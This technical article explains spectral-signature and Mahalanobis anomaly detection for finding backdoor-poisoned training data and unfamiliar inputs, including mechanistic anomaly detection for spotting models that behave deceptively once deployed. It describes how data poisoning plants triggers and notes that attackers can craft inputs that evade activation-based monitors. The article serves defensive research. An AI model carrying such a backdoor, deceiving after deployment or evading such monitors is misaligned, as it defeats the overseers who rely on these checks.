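# Covariance-based anomaly detection in activations: spectral signatures and Mahalanobis scores

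## What the covariance of activations shows, and which detection job it serves

Covariance-based anomaly detection is a family of statistical methods for finding inputs that a neural network handles in an unusual way. The methods compare the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input, with the usual spread of activations over many inputs. Engineers use them mainly to find tampered examples in a training set and to flag new inputs unlike those on which they already trust the network. Both uses start from the covariance matrix of the activations, but finding tampered examples relies mainly on the directions in which activations vary most, while flagging unfamiliar inputs relies mainly on those in which they vary least. A detector that suits one use can therefore miss what the other needs to catch.

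### Activations and their covariance

A neural network passes its input through a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a chosen layer produces for an input is that input's activation, a vector h with N coordinates. Near the output of an image classifier, N may be 512. In Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, each layer produces a vector with N = 4,096 for every token (a word or piece of a word).

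To describe the usual spread, an engineer runs many inputs through the network, records h for each one and takes the average, μ. Subtracting μ from h gives the centred activation, h − μ. The covariance matrix C is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over all the inputs, an N by N table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the entry in row i and column j measures how much coordinates i and j rise and fall together.

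A two-coordinate example shows what the covariance matrix C contains. Suppose each coordinate has variance 2.005 and the covariance between them is 1.995. The coordinates are strongly correlated, so on a plot the activations form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. The eigenvectors of C give the axes of this cloud. The variance is 2.005 + 1.995 = 4 along the long axis, (1, 1)/√2, and 2.005 − 1.995 = 0.01 along the short axis, (1, −1)/√2. These variances are the eigenvalues of C, λ₁ and λ₂, and their square roots, 2 and 0.1, are the standard deviations along the axes. The long axis is also the top singular vector of the centred activations.

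Measuring along these axes is easier than measuring along the original coordinates. For an eigenvector uᵢ, the projection yᵢ = uᵢ · (h − μ) is how far the activation lies from the mean in that direction. Whitening then divides each yᵢ by √λᵢ, which makes the thin cloud round, with variance 1 in every direction.

Suppose two new activations sit at (4, 0) and (0, 0.5) along the axes. The first is eight times farther from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is only 2 standard deviations out, while the second is 5. In the original coordinates, the second point lies 0.35 above the mean in one and 0.35 below it in the other. Each deviation is only a quarter of a standard deviation, so checking one coordinate at a time would find nothing. The second point is unusual because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together, and here they have moved in opposite directions.

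### Two scores from one matrix

The spectral score of an activation is its squared projection on the top singular vector:

spectral score = y₁²

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced it as a way to find tampered training images. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which goes back to a 1936 paper by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, uses every direction and divides each squared projection by the variance that is normal there:

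squared Mahalanobis distance = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_N²/λ_N

The Mahalanobis score is usually written (h − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μ), which equals the squared length of the whitened activation.

The two scores rank the example points in opposite order. The spectral score is 16 for (4, 0) and 0 for (0, 0.5), while the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4²/4 = 4 for (4, 0) and 0.5²/0.01 = 25 for (0, 0.5). The spectral score depends only on the direction of largest variance, whereas the Mahalanobis distance gives most weight, per unit of movement, to directions that normally vary little. As *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) explains, people who monitor factory sensors also rely on the distance rising faster when a reading moves along components that account for little of the normal variation.

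This tilt is stronger in a real network than in two dimensions. Each term yᵢ²/λᵢ averages exactly 1 over the reference inputs, regardless of λᵢ's size. With 512 coordinates, the nine highest-variance directions may hold most of the variance, but on average they contribute only 9 of the 512 points in a normal input's score.

Some detectors divide each original coordinate by its own standard deviation and ignore the off-diagonal entries of C. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such detector and explains that it uses this division because the most telling anomalies appeared in low-variance dimensions. The method needs only N variances instead of a full matrix, but it doesn't account for correlations. In the two-coordinate example, it would give (0, 0.5) a squared score of about 0.12 instead of 25.

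### Poisoned examples and unfamiliar inputs

Tran and colleagues chose the direction of largest variance because they were looking for backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that a network shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. An attacker plants it by poisoning the training data. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first such attack was BadNets, in 2017, which added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues used a single grey pixel as the trigger and poisoned the training data with pictures of planes that had this pixel and the label "bird". The trained network classified ordinary pictures as well as a clean one would, but it classified most planes with the grey pixel as birds.

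The trigger predicts the label perfectly, so training tends to amplify the internal signal it produces. The poisoned planes' activations then cluster away from those of the real birds, which adds variance along the line between the two groups, called the spectral signature. When Tran and colleagues added the poisoned planes to the birds, the largest singular value of the centred activations rose from 1,194 to 1,613. They could not get a usable separation from the raw pixels because ordinary variation between pictures hid the signal.

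An out-of-distribution input is a different sort of anomaly, one that comes from a different source than the training or reference data. An example is a photograph of a house number given to a network that has only learned to tell animals from vehicles. The network wasn't trained to respond to such an input, so there is no reason to expect one strong direction that marks it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to this problem, measuring from the nearest class mean rather than one overall mean, and found that it worked better than ordinary distance.

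Such comparisons usually use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it does not determine where to set the alarm threshold or how many false alarms to expect when anomalies are rare.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested which directions in the activations help detect unfamiliar inputs. They took a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave it house numbers from the SVHN dataset as anomalies, and split the sum in the Mahalanobis formula in two. The nine directions with the highest variance, which hold about 70% of the total, reached an AUROC of 0.881. The other 503 reached 0.9405, slightly above the 0.939 of the full score, and ordinary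 distance reached 0.893. Those 503 directions matter much less for classification. In a separate test on the same kind of activations, a simple classifier was right 94.1% of the time using only the top nine directions and 20.5% of the time using only the rest. This is one network and one pair of datasets, and Kamoi and Kobayashi chose the cut at nine arbitrarily. But the result fits the formula, and it explains why a detector that keeps only the largest components can lose much of the signal, even though those components are also useful for detection.

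### Three jobs

Which score to use depends on what data the engineer has. The table sets out the three common situations.

| Job | Data at hand | Usual score | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a contaminated set | A mixture of clean and poisoned examples, with no trusted data | Spectral score | Poisoned examples are a minority, with a known upper limit on their number. Their mean lies far enough from the clean mean, relative to the spread, to pull the top singular vector towards them. |
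| Scoring single inputs (online detection) | A trusted set, and one new input at a time | Squared Mahalanobis distance | The trusted set is clean, covers the normal variety of inputs, and is large enough to estimate the quiet directions. Anomalies move activations away from it. |
| Comparing a batch with a trusted set (offline detection) | A trusted set and a whole unlabelled batch | Quantum entropy (QUE) score, after whitening with the trusted covariance | The trusted set is clean. The batch holds enough anomalies to add visible variance, and harmless differences between batch and trusted set do not add more. |

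Cleaning a training set is the detection job with the least information to work with, and its success depends heavily on how many examples are poisoned. If a fraction ε of the examined examples is poisoned, and their mean lies a distance Δ from the clean mean, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two means. NIST notes that cleaning works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and less well against stealthy attacks. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that planting a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters took roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set was. The study measured attacks rather than defences, but if that number stays fixed while the data grows, ε shrinks, and the spectral signature shrinks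 with it unless Δ grows to compensate.

The distinction between online and offline detection comes from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). Online detection suits high-stakes settings, where the operator has to catch bad behaviour the first time it occurs. Offline detection suits an operator who can let some anomalies through, collect them, and improve the detector over time. It catches anomalies later, but it can use the whole batch as evidence, since many inputs that deviate in the same direction are more suspicious than any one alone.

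The two-dimensional example shows why whitening is necessary. If a tenth of a batch clusters around (0, 0.5), with the same spread as the normal inputs, the variance across the cloud rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.0325. This is still far below the variance of 4 along the cloud, so the top singular vector of the raw batch does not move and the spectral score misses the anomalies. To change the top direction, the anomalous group would have to be about 6.7 away from the mean, or 67 times the normal standard deviation across the cloud. Whitening the batch with the trusted covariance makes the variance 1 along the cloud and 3.25 across it, so the top direction now points at the anomalies. Johnston and colleagues likewise interpret a large component after whitening as a direction of excess variance. The QUE score weights directions by their excess variance, so it falls between the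 Mahalanobis distance and the projection onto the top direction alone.

### The harder aim: unusual computation

In all three jobs, an anomaly is an activation in an unusual place. Some researchers also want to detect unusual computation, where the network reaches an output by a different internal process from the one it uses on the trusted set. Paul Christiano stated this problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents.

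Christiano's example is a model that is excellent at predicting what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict a diamond on screen because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The predicted images are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the output which reason applies. But if there is a set of past situations in which the diamond appeared on camera only because it was really there, one can ask whether a new prediction came about for that normal reason.

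Let f be the model combined with some property of its output, such as "the diamond will appear safe", and let D be a dataset on which f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x\*, the task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones. The anomaly is in how f handles x\*, regardless of whether x\* looks odd, since a model may process a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally.

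Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) give a more concrete case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. An image classifier can answer "airplane" because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it has a checkerboard trigger. Backdoors have become the standard test for this reason. ARC proposed them as a clean setting with two qualitatively different mechanisms, where researchers can easily check whether a detector works and can build examples even in tiny models. The task is to recognise an attack when it arrives, which Christiano expects to be far easier than inspecting the network beforehand and deciding whether it has a backdoor.

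The approach is attractive because the detector needs no description of the anomaly. A conventional classifier of bad behaviour needs examples of it, and there are none to collect for the cases that worry Christiano most, such as a model that answers honestly throughout training and starts to deceive only once deployed. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, and asked whether one can detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. Johnston and colleagues distinguish the approach from ordinary backdoor detection on the same basis, since backdoor methods usually assume a rare codeword or pattern in the input.

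Some evidence suggests that a detector with no description of what to look for can improve detection in practice. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, a 2026 benchmark of monitors, includes tests of guard models, which are classifiers trained to spot unsafe behaviour. Adding a Mahalanobis score and a perplexity score (a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model) raised the share of misaligned cases caught by 7 percentage points on average. The guard model still accounted for much of the detection, and the gain is for the two added scores together.

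A detector fitted only to normal data will raise false alarms on inputs that are new but harmless. ARC acknowledges that if nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted set, then a clever defence against a real robber is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to be safe. In a later post called *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can draw a boundary that separates tampering from every benign novelty, and suspects that even a robber with a slightly different drill would set off the alarm. The researcher adds that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm for the general problem.

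Covariance methods can be run in practice, but they are a stand-in for what Christiano asked for, since a mean and a covariance record where activations usually lie and do not describe how the network computes its output from them. Using these methods to find unusual computation relies on the hypothesis, stated explicitly by Johnston and colleagues, that anomalous processing produces statistical outliers. The methods can give a false alarm when an unfamiliar input gets a high score although the network processes it as usual. They can also miss an attack, because an attacker can craft inputs that trigger the harmful behaviour while the activations stay within their usual region. Keenan and colleagues built a method that avoids activations altogether for this reason.

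## Cleaning a poisoned training set with the top singular vector

A developer who trains a network on outside data often has no clean copy to compare it with. Tran and colleagues designed their method for this situation, so it needs only the suspect data, a network trained on that data, and an upper limit on the number of examples an attacker could have poisoned. The method examines one label at a time, because an attacker who wants the network to classify pictures with the trigger as "bird" has to put such pictures among the training examples labeled "bird".

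### The procedure

1. Train the network on the whole suspect set, poison included.
2. Choose a late layer, take all the examples of one label, and record the activation h that the layer produces for each.
3. Average these activations to get μ, and subtract μ from each.
4. Stack the centred activations as the rows of a matrix and compute its top singular vector, v.
5. Give each example the spectral score (v · (h − μ))².
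6. Delete the examples with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the upper limit on poisoned examples.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from random starting weights on what is left.

The developer first trains a network on the poisoned data because the activations separate the poison only once the network has learned to respond to the trigger. They then discard this network because it contains the backdoor.

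Suppose a label has 5,000 clean examples and 500 poisoned ones, and the defender sets the upper limit on poisoned examples at exactly 500. The method deletes 1.5 times the limit, or 750 examples, so it removes at least 250 clean ones even if it finds all the poison. The defender does not know which label the attacker chose, so the published algorithm deletes 750 examples from every label. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, that means deleting 7,500 images to remove at most 500 poisoned ones. If the defender sets the limit too low, at 100, the method deletes only 150 examples and leaves at least 350 poisoned ones, however well it ranks them.

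Step 4 can also run out of memory when the activation vectors are long. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) used a layer with 8,192 numbers per image. NumPy's default solver failed on matrices of about 5,000 rows, so Tamang switched to a different one. Another option is a solver that computes only the first singular vector, since the score doesn't use the others.

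### Why the top direction points at the poison

Let the clean examples of a label have mean μ_D and covariance Σ_D, and let the poisoned ones have mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W. Poisoned examples make up a fraction ε of the label, and Δ = μ_D − μ_W is the gap between the two means. The mean of the mixture lies on the line between them, at a distance of ε‖Δ‖ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. Measured from the mixture's mean, each group's spread is its own covariance plus a term for how far off-centre the group sits:

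clean examples: Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ

poisoned examples: Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ

Weighting these by 1 − ε and ε and adding them gives the covariance of the whole label:

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term is the spectral signature. It adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the means and none at right angles to it. If this makes that line the direction of largest variance, the top singular vector lies close to it, and projecting onto that vector separates the two groups.

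A toy case with two coordinates shows the turn. Let the clean activations have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and let the poisoned ones have the same spread but sit 10 further along the second axis. Without poison, the top direction is the first axis. With 5% poison, the second axis gains 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75, which brings its variance to 5.75, and it becomes the top direction. A typical poisoned example now lies 9.5 from the mean along that axis and scores about 90, while the clean examples average 1.25. In a set of 1,000 examples, the method would delete 75: all 50 poisoned ones and 25 clean ones. (At 2% poison the second axis stays below 4 and the method looks in the wrong direction, which a robust covariance estimate can repair.)

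Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the poison is sure to separate. Let σ² be the largest variance that either group has in any direction, and let ε be below one half. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cut-off on the score leaves less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones below it. The rarer the poison, the wider the gap has to be:

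| Poisoned fraction ε | Poisoned examples in a label of 5,000 | Gap ‖Δ‖ that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 11.0σ |
| 1% | 50 | 24.5σ |
| 0.1% | 5 | 77.5σ |

The proof first shows that v is roughly aligned with Δ. Since v is the direction of largest variance, the variance along it is at least the variance along Δ, which is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The variance along v is also at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)². Combined with the condition on the gap, these bounds give (v · Δ)² ≥ ⅔‖Δ‖². So v lies within about 35° of the line between the means, and the means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

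The rest follows from Chebyshev's inequality. At most a fraction 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean, so with k = 1/√ε, all but a fraction ε of each group lies within σ/√ε of its own mean. These two intervals do not overlap. The spectral score measures distance from the mixture's mean rather than from a point between the groups, but this makes little difference when ε is small, because the mixture's mean is then almost equal to the clean mean.

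The lemma allows nearly a fraction ε of the clean examples to land above the cut-off, so in the worst case a defender would have to delete almost 2ε of the label's examples to be sure of removing every poisoned example above it. Step 6 deletes only 1.5ε, which saves clean data but relies on real activations separating clean and poisoned examples better than in the worst case.

That is reasonable, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for distributions with very heavy tails. In the toy case, the lemma would require a gap of 21.9, but a gap of 10 was enough. For a finite training set, Tran and colleagues replace the constant 6 with 10 and require the number of examples n to grow in proportion to d log n/ε, where d is the dimension of the activation. The guarantee therefore needs both a wider gap and more data when the poison is rarer.

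### The 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on a standard residual network, an image classifier whose layers add corrections to a running result. They chose eight pairs of labels, four by hand (such as horses labelled "deer") and four at random (such as ships labelled "frog"). The trigger for each pair was a single pixel, an X or an L, with a random colour and position. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images carrying the trigger to the 5,000 clean images of the target label. They call these rates 5% and 10%, measured against the clean images, but the added images make up 4.8% and 9.1% of all images with that label.

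Poisoning had a large effect on the activations. For birds, the top singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613. For cats with 500 poisoned cars added, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second singular value rose only from 892 to 1,031.

The published figures imply that neither of these two attacks met the lemma's condition. Adding the poisoned planes moved the mean activation of the bird label by 6.19. This shift equals ε‖Δ‖, and ε was 500/5,500, so the gap between the real birds and the poisoned planes was about 68. The largest standard deviation among the clean birds, σ, was 1,194/√5,000, or about 16.9. The gap was therefore about 4σ, but the lemma requires at least 8.1σ. For the cats, the gap was 5.6σ. The method still never left more than seven of the 500 poisoned images in this network's training set, so the lemma explains the mechanism well but is a poor guide to when the method will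 fail.

The table gives some of the results. Attack success is the share of test images containing the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's label. The last column gives this share for a network trained without poisoned data.

| Target label | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
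| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Cat (another attack) | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen runs in the main results. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the clean network's rate in all sixteen, although one run in the fuller results ended 1.5 points above it. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images stayed at about 92% to 93%, even though the method also deleted clean training images. But because it deletes the images furthest out along the top direction, it could remove a rare kind of bird from the training set without changing average accuracy much.

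In the run that left 57 poisoned images in the data, retraining still brought attack success down to 2%. The method does not have to find every poisoned image, as long as too few remain to plant the backdoor again. The most poisoned images survived in the runs where the network had learned the backdoor least well. This fits the theory, since a network that responds weakly to the trigger shifts the poisoned activations less, so Δ is smaller and the signature is weaker.

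The choice of layer is harder to reproduce in practice. The method worked on many of the later layers, and Tran and colleagues reported results for the second-to-last residual unit because using it removed the most poisoned images on average. They could compare layers this way because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would have to plant a test backdoor to make the same comparison.

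Some simpler alternatives did not work. The signal did not show up in the raw pixels, even when the usual random flips and shifts were left out of training so that the trigger stayed in the same place. The length of the activation vector and its projection on a random direction both left a lot of overlap between clean and poisoned images. The singular-vector method gave similar results on a second type of network, VGG, where at most 23 of 500 poisoned images remained after cleaning. With only 250 poisoned images, VGG often did not learn the backdoor.

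Ordinary variety within a label could also hide the signature, because it raises σ. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", and added poisoned images of cars to it. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs, and attack success fell from roughly 90% or more to 0.3% or less. In the reverse attack, with poisoned pets labelled "automobile", at most six poisoned images remained. These results are reassuring, but the test was fairly mild because cats and dogs are more alike than the contents of many real labels.

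### Can a detector tell a trigger from an ordinary feature?

The 2018 abstract describes the spectral signature as a property of all known backdoor attacks. The experiments supported this for small visible marks on mislabelled pictures. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which Mądry also co-authored, argues that no detector can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. The argument starts from robust statistics, the field that the spectral method comes from. Guarantees in that field depend on knowing something about the shape of the clean data, for instance that it is roughly Gaussian, and almost no such knowledge exists for photographs.

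Without it, they argue, a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats on some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photo collection. The pictures were still plausible and their labels were still correct, but the trained network became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. It is unclear whether a detector should flag the cat pictures with hats.

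An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier work found that adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 classifier predict "deer". A rule that catches every pattern able to change the network's prediction in this way would have to flag real tennis balls and real deer.

The spectral method assumes that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's activations. However, the signature term ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ depends on a group's size and its distance from the other examples, so it would be just as large for a clean group of the same size at the same distance. If 5% of the bird pictures came from one unusual camera, and the network represented those pictures differently, they could define the top direction and the method would delete them.

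This argument refutes the broad reading of the 2018 claim, but it doesn't rule out the method. It concerns detection with no assumptions, whereas the lemma has explicit ones that a defender can compare with the attacks they expect. A defender can also clean a dataset without knowing whether anybody meant harm. Deleting the cats in hats would remove the attacker's means of control regardless of who put the hats there, though the network would have seen fewer cats in hats. Tennis balls are a harder case, because it makes no sense to delete them from the "tennis ball" label. Where wrong deletions would do real damage, it makes sense for a person to check the highest-scoring examples before deleting them.

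Khaddaj and colleagues respond by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as the effect of adding one more training example that has it. If g(k) is the network's average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly k other examples with it, the feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k). A working backdoor trigger has to be strong at some value of k, because the network does not respond to the trigger when k = 0 but does when k equals the number of poisoned examples. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

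This assumption is more attractive than separation in the activations because the attack needs a strong trigger to work. But using it takes far more computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random parts of the data in each of eight settings, while the spectral method needs two training runs. The assumption also failed in one setting, where the poison was so plentiful that adding more no longer changed the output. Strength picked out the poisoned examples there with an AUROC of only 0.61, which rose to 0.99 when the networks were trained on smaller random subsets. When Khaddaj and colleagues deleted the examples their algorithm ranked highest and trained on the rest, the resulting networks classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly in all eight settings.

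### When the poison is no longer a small minority

The same study includes a re-run of the spectral method, with uneven results. The measure is again the share of triggered images that the retrained network classifies correctly, and about 85% would be a full repair. The method did best against clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images that keep their correct labels. It raised the share from 42% to 86% in one such attack. The 2018 experiments had not covered clean-label attacks, so this extends the evidence for the signature. Against mislabelled images at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, the method raised the share from 20% to 31% in one setting and from 50% to 78% in another. At a rate of 5%, the share barely rose, from 13% to 14% and from 11% to 13%.

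More poison can be harder to find, even though the signature grows with ε(1 − ε) until ε reaches one half. The score depends on distance from the mixture's mean, which moves towards the poison as ε grows. When 9% of a label's examples are poisoned, their centre is ten times as far from the mean as the clean examples' centre, so its squared distance is 100 times as large. At one third, the squared distance is only four times as large. At one half, the two centres are equally far from the mean, so the score can't show which side an example is on, even if the top singular vector points exactly at the poison.

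Small-sounding rates can reach this point because many studies count poison as a share of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, 10% of the whole set is 5,000 images. If an attacker moves them all into one label, they equal that label's 5,000 clean images. Tamang ran this case on CIFAR-10 with a white square as the trigger and five random seeds per rate:

| Poison, share of whole set | Poison, share of target label | Attack success | Published AUROC | AUROC within the target label |
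|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0.58 |

The last column gives the within-label AUROC, calculated from the label sizes and the published AUROC, which pools all ten labels. Tamang replaces each spectral score with its percentile rank within its label, so the top-ranked images in every clean label score as high as the poisoned ones. At the 5% rate, even a perfect ranking inside the target label could reach only 0.85 on the published measure. Within the label, the method still ranked well when a third of the images were poisoned but failed when half were, as expected from the geometry. The same pooling probably explains much of the decline on a set of chest X-rays, where the published AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.894. This is a single-author preprint with a small network that reached only about 77% accuracy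 on CIFAR-10, so the pattern is more informative than the exact values.

The largest independent comparison, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is harder to interpret. It ran 11,492 pairings of attack and defence across four datasets, four network types and five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10% of the whole training set. Against spectral signatures, attack success mostly rose with the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the filter misses more poisoned examples when the training set contains more of them.

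The filter's setting may explain much of this. Wu, Chen and colleagues list one fixed value for spectral signatures, a cut at the 85th percentile, in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, which accompanied the 2022 version of the benchmark. If this means deleting the top 15% of each label, and if the later runs kept it, the filter could remove at most about 1,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images at the 10% rate on CIFAR-10, leaving some 3,500 even with a perfect score. At the 1% rate, the same cut could remove all 500. Attacks with very few poisoned images often work less well even without the filter, so low attack success at the lowest rates does not show that the filter found those images.

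Wu and colleagues also report that the method's results varied relatively little between datasets when 5% of the whole training set was poisoned. Results can be this consistent because a defence fails on every dataset. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, 500 for each of its 100 labels. If an attacker relabels 5% of the set, or 2,500 images, to one label, the poisoned images outnumber that label's clean images five to one, and the clean images then tend to get the highest spectral scores. Comparing published results therefore requires first converting the poisoning rate into a share of the target label.

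### Current use as a first filter

Recent work tends to pair the 2018 method with activation clustering, which splits each label's activations into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect. Tamang averages the two signals in an open-source tool meant for hospitals checking imaging models. On the chest X-rays, the combined score reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 at the 10% rate, it did no better than the spectral score alone. Clustering always returns two groups, even in a clean label, so the tool flags the smaller one only if it makes up 35% of the label or less. Like the spectral method, clustering assumes that the poison is a minority, so it adds little protection when that assumption fails. With half the label poisoned, neither group was small enough to qualify, and clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs.

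*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian et al., 2026) also combines spectral signatures with clustering, but in federated learning, where many participants train a shared network without showing one another their data. Each participant uses both methods to find suspicious examples in its own data, since some poison may not stand out along the top singular direction. It then trains a small generator to imitate those examples and sends the generator to the central server. After the shared network is trained, the server uses the combined generators to produce trigger-like images and trains the network to stop responding to them. This reduced attack success to as low as 3.88%, with accuracy above 91%, but these results are for the whole system and don't show how much the spectral step contributed. The method also relies on malicious participants, who have poisoned their own data, to run the filter honestly.

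## Recovering a weak signature with a robust covariance estimate

Poison can lie far from the clean examples and still be too rare to change the direction of the top singular vector. In the earlier toy case, with clean variances of 4 and 1 and poison shifted by 10 along the second axis, 5% poison was enough to make that axis the top direction. At 2%, the second axis gains only 0.02 × 0.98 × 10² = 1.96, which brings its variance to 2.96, so the top singular vector stays on the first axis. Clean and poisoned examples have the same distribution along the first axis, so the spectral score ranks them at random. With 20 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, the method would delete 30 examples and, on average, remove fewer than one of the 20.

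The poisoned examples are still ten standard deviations from the clean mean along the second axis, but the spectral score misses them because activations normally vary more along the first. Whitening with the clean covariance changes the variances along the two axes to 1 and 2.96, which makes the second axis the top direction. A typical poisoned example then scores about 96, while clean ones average about 1, so the same number of deletions, 30, removes all 20 poisoned examples and 10 clean ones.

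A defender with only a contaminated set doesn't know the clean covariance. The covariance of the whole set is a poor substitute because it includes the variance that the poison adds. If the whole set has variances of 4 and 2.96 along two directions, dividing each variance by itself makes both 1, and neither direction stands out.

The poisoned examples are still 5.7 standard deviations out after this whitening, so in two dimensions their length would be enough to identify them. But moving the poison further out also raises the variance that whitening divides by. If ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned, the shift can add at most (1 − ε)/ε to the squared length, which is 49 at 2% poison and 9 at 10%. With 100 directions, the squared lengths of clean Gaussian examples average 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so a difference of 9 is too small to distinguish the poisoned examples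 reliably.

### Estimating the clean covariance from contaminated data

In one dimension, the median and the interquartile range give reliable estimates even when some of the data are bad. Their classical counterparts in high dimensions either take too long to compute or become less accurate as the dimension grows. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced a faster alternative called the filter, and *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) made it usable in practice. The filter searches for a one-dimensional test that the data fail, finds a cut-off beyond which there are more examples than clean data would produce, deletes those examples and repeats.

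When the goal is the covariance, the test can't be the variance in some direction, because the filter doesn't yet know what variance is normal. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes the way around this. A covariance is itself a mean, the average of the products of pairs of coordinates, so the filter can examine how much those products vary. This depends on the fourth moments of the data. If the clean data are Gaussian, their covariance determines their fourth moments, and the filter can compare the two:

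1. Compute the covariance of the remaining examples and whiten them with it.
2. Delete any example that is far longer than a Gaussian sample of this size would contain, and start again if there were any.
3. Among all weighted sums of squares and products of the whitened coordinates, find the one whose variance most exceeds its Gaussian value.
4. If the excess is small, stop and return the current covariance.
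5. Otherwise, delete the examples with extreme values of that sum and go back to step 1.

In the toy case, whitening with the contaminated covariance gives the second coordinate a variance of 1, as it would for clean data. But the coordinate's fourth power averages about 23, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, because 2% of the examples supply most of the variance. The filter therefore selects the square of that coordinate and deletes the examples where that square is largest. These examples are the poisoned ones, so the next covariance estimate is close to the clean covariance.

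The filter also assumes that the data have mean zero, but the mean of a contaminated set is too unreliable to subtract. Pairing the examples and dividing the difference within each pair by √2 removes the mean and keeps the covariance. One poisoned example contaminates its whole pair, so the contaminated fraction roughly doubles. After the covariance is estimated, a similar filter can estimate the mean.

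Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that this works when the clean data are Gaussian, even if an attacker inspects the clean examples and replaces a small fraction ε of them with arbitrary ones. The error is of order ε log(1/ε) and does not grow with the dimension d, but the number of examples must be of order d²/ε² times logarithmic factors. For activations with 4,096 numbers and 5% poison, d²/ε² is nearly 7 billion. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per label, which by the same formula is enough for about three dimensions. Running the filter on activations therefore means using it well outside the conditions that the proof covers.

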